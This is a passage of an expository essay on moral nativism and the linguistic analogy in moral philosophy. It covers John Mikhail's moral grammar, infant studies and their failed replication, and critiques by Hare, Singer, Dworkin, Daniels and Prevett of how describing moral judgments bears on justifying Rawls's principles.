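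In linguistics, the argument is strongest when researchers can point to a particular mistake that children never make. Hauser, Young and Cushman give the example of shortening "is". English-speaking children say "Frank's foolish" but do not say "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", although nobody has told them not to. A moral nativist similarly needs a moral distinction that children draw correctly although nothing in their experience could have taught it to them.

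In a 2007 article, Mikhail cites several studies of young children. Three- and four-year-olds distinguish between two acts with the same result if the agents had different purposes. They also distinguish moral offences, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Children of five or six excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts, but not someone who was mistaken about right and wrong.

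Children do this impressively young, but their experience may be rich enough to explain it. By the age of four, a child has often heard adults ask whether she did something on purpose. Parents also tend to respond to hitting by pointing out that it hurts, and to bad manners by citing a rule, which could help her to tell moral offences from conventional ones. Adults say much less to children about means and side effects, so double effect is a better candidate for an innate principle. But the evidence for it comes from older children. Mikhail and Sorrentino reported in 1999 that children aged 8 to 12 know the principle, and even an eight-year-old has had years to learn it.

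Mikhail's *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020), written for *The Oxford Handbook of Moral Psychology*, reviews a wider range of research, including work on empathy and altruism in humans and other primates, moral cognition in infants and toddlers, the brain, and moral universals. Some of this research may show that we are born with a concern for others, which is different from being born with a principle about when we may harm one person to save five.

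The best-known experiment with infants did not replicate in a much larger study. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, in a project called ManyBabies 4 (2024). They had usable results from 567 infants, some of whom saw the original scene while others saw the characters push an inanimate object. Only 49 per cent of those who saw the original scene chose the helper, about as many as if they had chosen at random. Infants may still prefer helpers in other experiments or at a later age, but moral nativists can no longer rely on this experiment.

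### Could children learn the principles?

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues dispute the claim that general methods of learning are not enough. They ask why people suppose that a rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it. For instance, a child may learn that she must not drop litter without concluding that she must pick up everyone else's. They suggest that she prefers the narrowest rule that fits her examples, as children seem to do when they learn what a word means.

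This preference makes statistical sense. Suppose a narrow rule forbids four kinds of act, while a broad rule forbids the same four and also four kinds of failure to act. A child sees adults condemn three violations, all of them acts. Under the narrow rule, every violation must be an act. Under the broad rule, if each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the probability that all three are acts is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by eight to one, even though they are consistent with both.

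In their experiments, adults often settled on the narrow rule after a single example, which is too quick for this calculation to explain. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols found in 2017 that they could change this bias toward the narrow rule, which might seem innate. People who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing. Ayars and Nichols conclude that people may have acquired the usual bias from the many rules they already know, most of which forbid acts.

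These experiments considerably weaken the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because they show how someone could learn a subtle distinction that nobody had explained to her. They do not refute nativism, because the participants were adults and the main distinction was between doing and allowing, not between means and side effects. Mikhail could also reply that a learner can choose only between rules she can think of. A child with no concept of intention could not infer a rule about intentional harm from any number of examples. But people also use that concept to predict what others will do, so even if it is innate, it may not be specifically moral.

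Some people may also learn double effect from their religion, since it has a long history in Catholic moral theology. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili raises this possibility in a dissertation that defends a social learning account of morality. The data from Hauser and colleagues give it little support. Of those who judged both the Ned and Oscar cases in one sitting, 5.6 per cent of Catholics treated the two differently, compared with 7.2 per cent of people with no religion and 2 per cent of Protestants.

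### Universal rules and a separate faculty

In *Is Morality Innate?*, Prinz argues that morality is a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. He counts a trait as innate only if we acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it. He compares morality to fleas in a circus, which seem to play catch but are pushing away a ball that the trainer has coated with a chemical they dislike. He thinks we make moral rules out of emotions, a liking for company and an ability to see what keeps a society stable.

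Prinz is particularly sceptical of a universal rule against harm. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy once became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village. A nativist may say that everyone forbids harm unless there is an overriding reason for it. Prinz replies that this claim is trivial unless the nativist can list the overriding reasons, because otherwise it allows any exception.

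Mikhail has offered something like such a list. In a 2009 article on comparative criminal law, he argues that the ban on homicide is universal or nearly so, and that legal systems recognise a fairly short and similar set of justifications and excuses, such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of emptiness, but it is weaker evidence of innateness because many countries took their criminal codes from a few European models, often under colonial rule.

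Mikhail need not claim that all moral rules are the same everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls the linguistic analogy perhaps the most influential account combining innate and cultural factors. Chomsky thinks that all languages share certain principles and that experience fixes a limited number of options, such as whether prepositions come before or after their nouns. Moral systems might vary in the same way. To establish that they do, someone would have to specify the moral options and show that moral systems stay within them.

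Martin argues that the moral grammar either has the wrong contents or is the wrong model, and this dilemma also bears on innateness. If only the contents are wrong, Mikhail can replace a rule, as linguists often do. He might, for instance, give up double effect and keep the act trees. But the argument from the poverty of the stimulus would then lose its best example, since children cannot be born with a principle that adults do not have. If the whole model is wrong, there is no moral grammar whose acquisition needs explaining. Martin allows that morality might still be innate in some other way.

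Evidence from the brain has not supported the idea of a separate moral faculty. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, report that moral judgment uses networks across the brain that we also use for emotion, memory, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. A separate moral faculty could still exist, because a mental faculty need not have its own place in the brain. But in Mikhail's model, people work out causes and intentions before they apply any moral rule, so much of what the model describes need not be specifically moral.

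### Where moral nativism stands

Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a shift away from strong nativism and towards moral learning. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) sets out the foundations of that approach, which draws on theories of how people update their beliefs and learn from reward. Researchers in this tradition can accept that people make fast, unconscious and structured moral judgments, but they disagree with Mikhail about where the structure comes from.

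By 2025, the dispute was no longer at the centre of the field. Malle and Robbins (2025) introduce a large handbook in *Modern Moral Psychology* by dividing the subject into behaviour, judgments, sanctions, emotions and communication. They mention biological and evolutionary contributions to morality, but list moral learning among the topics the handbook does not treat in depth. Mikhail's work on how people analyse acts has fared better. They cite him among the critics who found emotion-based theories of moral judgment too vague, and suggest that later researchers developed more detailed models of information processing partly in response.

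## Whether describing moral judgment can justify moral principles

Even if Mikhail is right that people judge trolley problems with an unconscious, partly innate moral grammar, we would still not know whether it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer made this kind of objection to Rawls soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared. Both were utilitarians, who hold that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall and so often have to conclude that people's intuitions are mistaken.

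Hare (1919–2002), a British moral philosopher, accepted that linguists can test a grammar against what people say when they speak carefully because, he wrote, speakers' intuitions are in the end authoritative about what is correct in their language. But he thought people's moral judgments have no such authority over what is right, so a theory that fits them is anthropology and describes only what people think one ought to do. A careful observer in seventeenth-century Europe might have produced an excellent theory of when people thought it right to burn a witch, but the theory would not have shown that burning witches was right.

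The philosopher Peter Singer went further in a 1974 article. He suggested that our intuitive judgments may come from religions we have discarded, from warped views of sex, or from customs that helped a group survive in conditions that no longer exist. For example, a woman may feel sure that an unmarried couple should not live together because she absorbed this view from a church she no longer believes in, or from grandparents who grew up before reliable contraception. Her judgment would still seem considered if she were calm, had nothing to gain, and had held it for years. Singer would have us set such judgments aside and start again from the most nearly self-evident axioms we can find. A utilitarian might begin with the axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's.

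### Mikhail's replies

Mikhail answers Hare much as he answers Nagel, by separating normative adequacy from the descriptive and explanatory questions that the analogy concerns. It is not odd for a moral philosopher to ask those questions, since philosophers have asked for centuries what moral knowledge consists of and where it comes from. Rawls himself calls a theory of justice "a theory of the moral sentiments", recalling the title of Adam Smith's 1759 book.

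This is a good defence of the analogy, but it concedes most of Hare's objection. Hare objected to the idea that we can justify moral principles by showing that they fit our judgments, and Rawls hoped to justify his principles. If the analogy has nothing to do with justification, he has to justify them some other way.

Mikhail objects that Singer assumes an answer to the question of where our intuitions come from. That question is empirical, and a research programme based on the analogy is supposed to settle it. Singer also cannot rule out an innate moral capacity by pointing to the influence of religion and custom, since children learn English from the people around them and may still need an innate capacity to do so.

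Mikhail begins his chapter on Ronald Dworkin with a passage on this subject by Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist. Pufendorf denies that we are born with propositions about what to do. He says we learn the basic maxims so early that we can't remember learning them, so we think of them as inborn, as we do our mother tongue. Pufendorf is a slightly awkward ally for Mikhail, because he is explaining why learned principles seem inborn.

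Singer's worry still holds after these replies. It requires only that some of our intuitions might come from dead religions, and that someone who rests a moral principle on intuitions can't tell which ones do. It wouldn't help much if the intuitions were innate, because natural selection favours whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, whether or not it led them to true moral beliefs. Singer made this argument himself in 2005. He suggested that we recoil from pushing the man because our ancestors could only kill at close range, and that we don't react this way to throwing a switch because they had no means of killing like that.

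But the worry applies to axioms as well as intuitions. We believe that everyone's good matters equally because it seems right when we think about it, so Singer has to show that this belief has a better origin than the ones he distrusts. Rawls avoids the difficulty by treating neither general principles nor particular convictions as self-evident.

### Three kinds of support for a principle

Mikhail thinks that an accurate description of our moral judgments helps to justify the principles it contains, though it cannot do so alone. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, Mikhail (2011) finds this view in Rawls' writings of 1950 and 1951. Rawls first describes our considered judgments, then treats the principles that correctly describe them as presumptively justified, meaning that we may accept them unless someone gives us a good reason not to. The presumption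 depends on what kind of judgments these are. We give some credit to a witness who was sober, had a clear view and has nothing to gain, and we might give similar credit to moral judgments that people make calmly, impartially and with knowledge of the facts.

This presumption is hard to reject altogether, because nobody can argue about ethics without relying on some moral judgment. But it is weak, and the woman who disapproves of unmarried couples could lose the presumption in favor of her judgment by learning where her disapproval came from.

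In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls also asks how people acquire a sense of justice, and on Mikhail's reading a good answer adds to the justification. That answer involves the original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about the world but not their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for all. The second requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible and to be attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity.

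Mikhail regards the original position as, among other things, a provisional model of how people acquire their sense of justice. His evidence is Rawls' remark that it "helps to explain our having a sense of justice". This is weak support, since children do not deliberate behind a veil of ignorance, and Rawls' own account of moral development is quite different. An explanation of where a judgment came from can also discredit it as easily as support it. Our confidence that cruelty is wrong might well grow if we found that children came to condemn it by learning to imagine how it feels to the victim, but not if we found only that their priests had told them so.

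Rawls does most to justify his principles when he argues that free and equal people would choose them. He considers the original position a fair procedure because nobody in it can favour herself, and he thinks a fair procedure makes its result fair too. Mikhail describes this as a requirement of rationality and concedes that linguistics has nothing like it. No one would defend the rules for English plurals by showing that rational people would have chosen them. So Rawls could not have taken this argument for his principles from Chomsky.

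In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin doubts that a hypothetical contract can justify principles by itself, because it "is no contract at all". Suppose an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, people who know their talents and circumstances may ask why they should be bound by what they would have accepted without knowing them. Dworkin concludes that the contract's force must come from a deeper theory, which he thinks takes individual rights as fundamental.

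Rawls' own answer is that we already accept the conditions of the original position, or could come to accept them after reflection. This is reasonable, but then the choice argument also rests on our considered judgments, here about what makes a procedure fair. Someone who distrusts such judgments in general, as Singer does, therefore can't take reassurance from it. For everyone else, the argument does give the principles some support, because our judgments about fair procedures and our judgments about particular institutions point to the same principles when they could easily have pointed to different ones.

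### How reflective equilibrium joins them

Mikhail noticed that Rawls explains reflective equilibrium in two different ways in *A Theory of Justice*. In Section 4, it is a step in justifying the original position. We describe fair conditions of choice, work out which principles people would choose under them, and compare those principles with our firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If they conflict, we can change the conditions or give up the conviction, and we go back and forth until everything fits. This account seems to be about which principles are justified. In Section 9, just after the comparison with grammar, reflective equilibrium is agreement between a person's judgments and a description of her sense of justice, so this account seems to be about which principles she has.

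Mikhail thinks the same principles might describe our sense of justice, help to explain how we acquired it, and be the ones that rational people would choose. Showing this would justify common-sense morality by giving it a rational foundation. He takes the idea from Nelson Goodman, whom Rawls cites in Section 4. Goodman thought that philosophers had wasted their time looking for a guarantee that inductive reasoning works. He wanted them to stop insisting on a sharp distinction between justifying induction and describing how people ordinarily practise it.

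Goodman's suggestion is less helpful here than it looks. Mikhail paraphrases it as a proposal to describe "ordinary, reliable inductive practice", but the word "reliable" is not in the passage he quotes. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman in 1980 that some people would still commit the gambler's fallacy after careful reflection, and that this would not make it a good way to reason. Describing only reliable practice avoids the problem, but then we need a way to tell which practices are reliable. We can partly check inductive methods by seeing whether their predictions come true, but moral judgments make no predictions we could check this way.

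On Mikhail's reading, Rawls claims less than this objection might suggest. He claims only that his principles are "more reasonable than" utilitarianism and their other rivals, and does not try to prove them correct. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky distinguished three things that linguists might want from a general theory of language. A discovery procedure would produce the right grammar for a body of sentences. A decision procedure would determine whether a proposed grammar was the best one for those sentences. An evaluation procedure would determine which of two proposed grammars was better for them. Chomsky thought it unreasonable to demand more than an evaluation procedure. According to Mikhail, Rawls makes only a comparative claim because he took the same view of moral theory.

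The result of a comparison depends on which theories are on the list, though. Dworkin imagines that we choose between Rawls' principles and classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure. We reject classical utilitarianism because we see no point in producing pleasure for its own sake, so we choose Rawls' principles. But we might have preferred average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average welfare, if it had been on the list. Classical utilitarianism might also lead a society to make more of the decisions that average utilitarianism requires than Rawls' principles would. In that case, we would have rejected the theory closer to the one we would have preferred. Dworkin notes that Rawls himself had no doubt that a much longer list would contain a better theory than his own.

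Linguists face the same risk when they compare two grammars, but they can accept it because they can wait for a better grammar. Mikhail can fairly say that it takes a theory to beat a theory, and that Rawls' critics have not produced one. This gives us a reason to prefer Rawls' principles for now, but little reason to think they are close to the truth.

### Dworkin's two models and I-morality

Dworkin used the short list example to argue about what moral intuitions are. On his natural model, intuitions are observations of moral facts that exist whether or not anyone recognises them. A philosopher infers principles from them as a naturalist infers the shape of an animal from fragments of its bones. On his constructive model, the philosopher is more like a sculptor who sets out to carve whatever animal best fits a pile of bones, without having to assume that such an animal ever lived. She wants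 her principles to fit her convictions because people who hold power over others have a responsibility to act on a consistent, public theory.

An official might think that guilt depends only on what a man intended, but also that it is unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder. Under the natural model, he may keep both convictions, as an astronomer keeps sound observations that nobody can yet reconcile. He must give one up under the constructive model, even if he hopes to find a principle later that allows both.

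Dworkin argues that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model. If intuitions were observations, dropping one to save a theory would be like erasing a footprint that didn't fit. Scientists can dismiss mirages because the laws of optics explain them, but Rawls lets us set aside a conviction that still seems sound. Rawls also prefers principles that people can easily understand and publicise, and he starts from convictions that his readers share. Dworkin sees no reason why either should lead us to moral facts.

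Mikhail thinks that Dworkin's two models of Rawls' theory leave out a third possibility. In *Ronald Dworkin and the Distinction between I-Morality and E-Morality*, a chapter of his 2011 book, Mikhail counts Dworkin among the few early commentators who showed enthusiasm for the linguistic analogy. Dworkin called it an "exciting, if imprecise" idea that the principles behind the original position partly constitute our moral capacity. He saw that this might mean only that a particular community takes the principles for granted, or that they are innate in everyone, and he worked with the less ambitious reading. He also remarked that Rawls describes his theory as a kind of psychology, but neither of the models he then offered treats it that way.

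Chomsky distinguishes I-language, the system in an individual speaker's mind, from E-language, which is language conceived as something outside the mind, such as a collection of sentences. Mikhail draws the same distinction for morality. E-morality is something outside the mind that moral judgments describe, as on the natural model. I-morality is a system inside an individual's mind, and her intuitions are evidence about it. In Dworkin's analogy of reconstructing an animal from its bones, the intuitions are bones from a real animal, which is the person's own sense of justice.

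A psychologist who sets aside a moral judgment because the person making it was exhausted has an explanation for the judgment, just as a physicist has one for a mirage. The explanation may be correct even if the person still feels sure of the judgment. It is also not a problem for the psychologist if different groups have different principles. She would find it harder to explain why Rawls wants principles that are easy to publicise, since the rules of a moral grammar might be as hard to state as those of English.

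Mikhail is right that the third possibility exists, and Rawls' talk of describing our moral capacity fits it better than either of Dworkin's models. But the constructive model was meant to show why anyone should act on the principles that reflection yields, and the study of I-morality does not show this. A psychologist who found that the official had two conflicting principles about attempted murder could record them both, but the official would still have to decide on a sentence. Rawls called his own view a form of constructivism in lectures he gave in 1980, which are not among the texts Mikhail interprets.

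### Prevett's defence against Daniels and Williams

In her 1990 MIT dissertation, Elizabeth Prevett wanted to show that someone can accept the analogy and still believe in moral facts that do not depend on what people think. Her supervisor, David Brink, is a well-known defender of such facts. Mikhail overlooked the dissertation when he wrote that nobody had defended the analogy at length.

Prevett rejects the assumption, which she finds in both Norman Daniels and the British philosopher Bernard Williams, that the analogy makes moral theory part of psychology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that linguistics is part of psychology because a theory must explain its evidence, the evidence for a grammar is speakers' intuitions, and explaining these requires describing what goes on in speakers' minds. Prevett replies that "intuition" can mean either the act of judging or what is judged.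 If a nurse judges that a patient has died, we might explain why he died, perhaps by citing a heart attack, or why she thinks he died, perhaps by mentioning that she could find no pulse. Only the second explanation is about her mind. Similarly, a moral theory might explain why it is wrong to break a promise without explaining why people think so.

This shows that a theory can rest on intuitions without being about them, but not that moral intuitions are good evidence of moral facts. The case for linguistic intuitions is stronger because, as Prevett says, people could not speak their language if they were badly mistaken about which sentences belong to it. Her argument for moral intuitions is more tentative. Great inequities tend to make a society unstable, so norms that have lasted long in many places probably give some consideration to everyone, and people may have learned to recognise such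 norms. But caste systems have lasted for many centuries, and Singer tells us to distrust long-standing customs. Prevett grants that moral judgments may be far less reliable than linguistic ones, because they affect our interests, our self-esteem and our sense of security.

She uses this concession well against Williams. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he objected that the linguistic model gives us no grounds for choosing between conflicting ethical beliefs. A linguist who finds that some Americans say "might could" and others reject it can simply record two dialects, but we can't treat a disagreement about torture that way. Prevett answers that linguists do overrule some judgments, when a psychological theory suggests that something has distorted them. A good theory of how self-interest or class bias distorts moral judgment could likewise give us a reason to side with one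 party to a dispute. That would settle some disputes, but not one between two people whose judgments show no sign of distortion.

Daniels thought that background theories, such as a theory of the person or of the role of morality in society, could do more. He used them to define wide reflective equilibrium, Rawls' 1975 name for the ambitious version. In narrow equilibrium, a person's principles fit her considered judgments. Wide equilibrium also requires both to fit the relevant background theories. Daniels believed that linguistics involves only narrow equilibrium. Prevett points out that linguists rely on background theories too, for instance about memory. She adds that people disagree about moral background theories, such as theories of which lives are most valuable, as much as they disagree about the judgments those theories are supposed to correct. Psychological theories of what distorts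 judgment might therefore do more to produce agreement.

Daniels argued that we should give up the linguistic analogy because it makes moral theory a branch of psychology, which he thought moral theory is not. Prevett rejects this argument by denying that the analogy has this implication. Mikhail also rejects the argument, but he accepts the implication and sees nothing wrong with it. He accuses Daniels of a "terminological sleight of hand" for defining wide reflective equilibrium so that it is no longer about anyone's sense of justice. For Rawls, people's moral psychology was the subject of both narrow and wide reflective equilibrium.

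Mikhail is the better interpreter of Rawls here. Daniels admitted in a footnote that Rawls had psychological approaches to linguistics in mind, and he limited his criticism to these. He exempted the view of Jerrold Katz, who thought that languages are abstract objects, much as some philosophers think numbers are. For the same reason, Daniels' criticism largely doesn't apply to Prevett's version of the analogy, on which a theory can use intuitions as evidence without being about the mind.

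The two defences lead to different assessments of the same theory. Suppose that everyone, after full reflection and with no sign of distortion, condemns pushing the man off the footbridge, but that pushing him is right. A theory that forbids the push could be a correct account of I-morality, and Mikhail would say that whether it is justified is a separate question. On Prevett's view, the theory would be false, however well it fitted the evidence.
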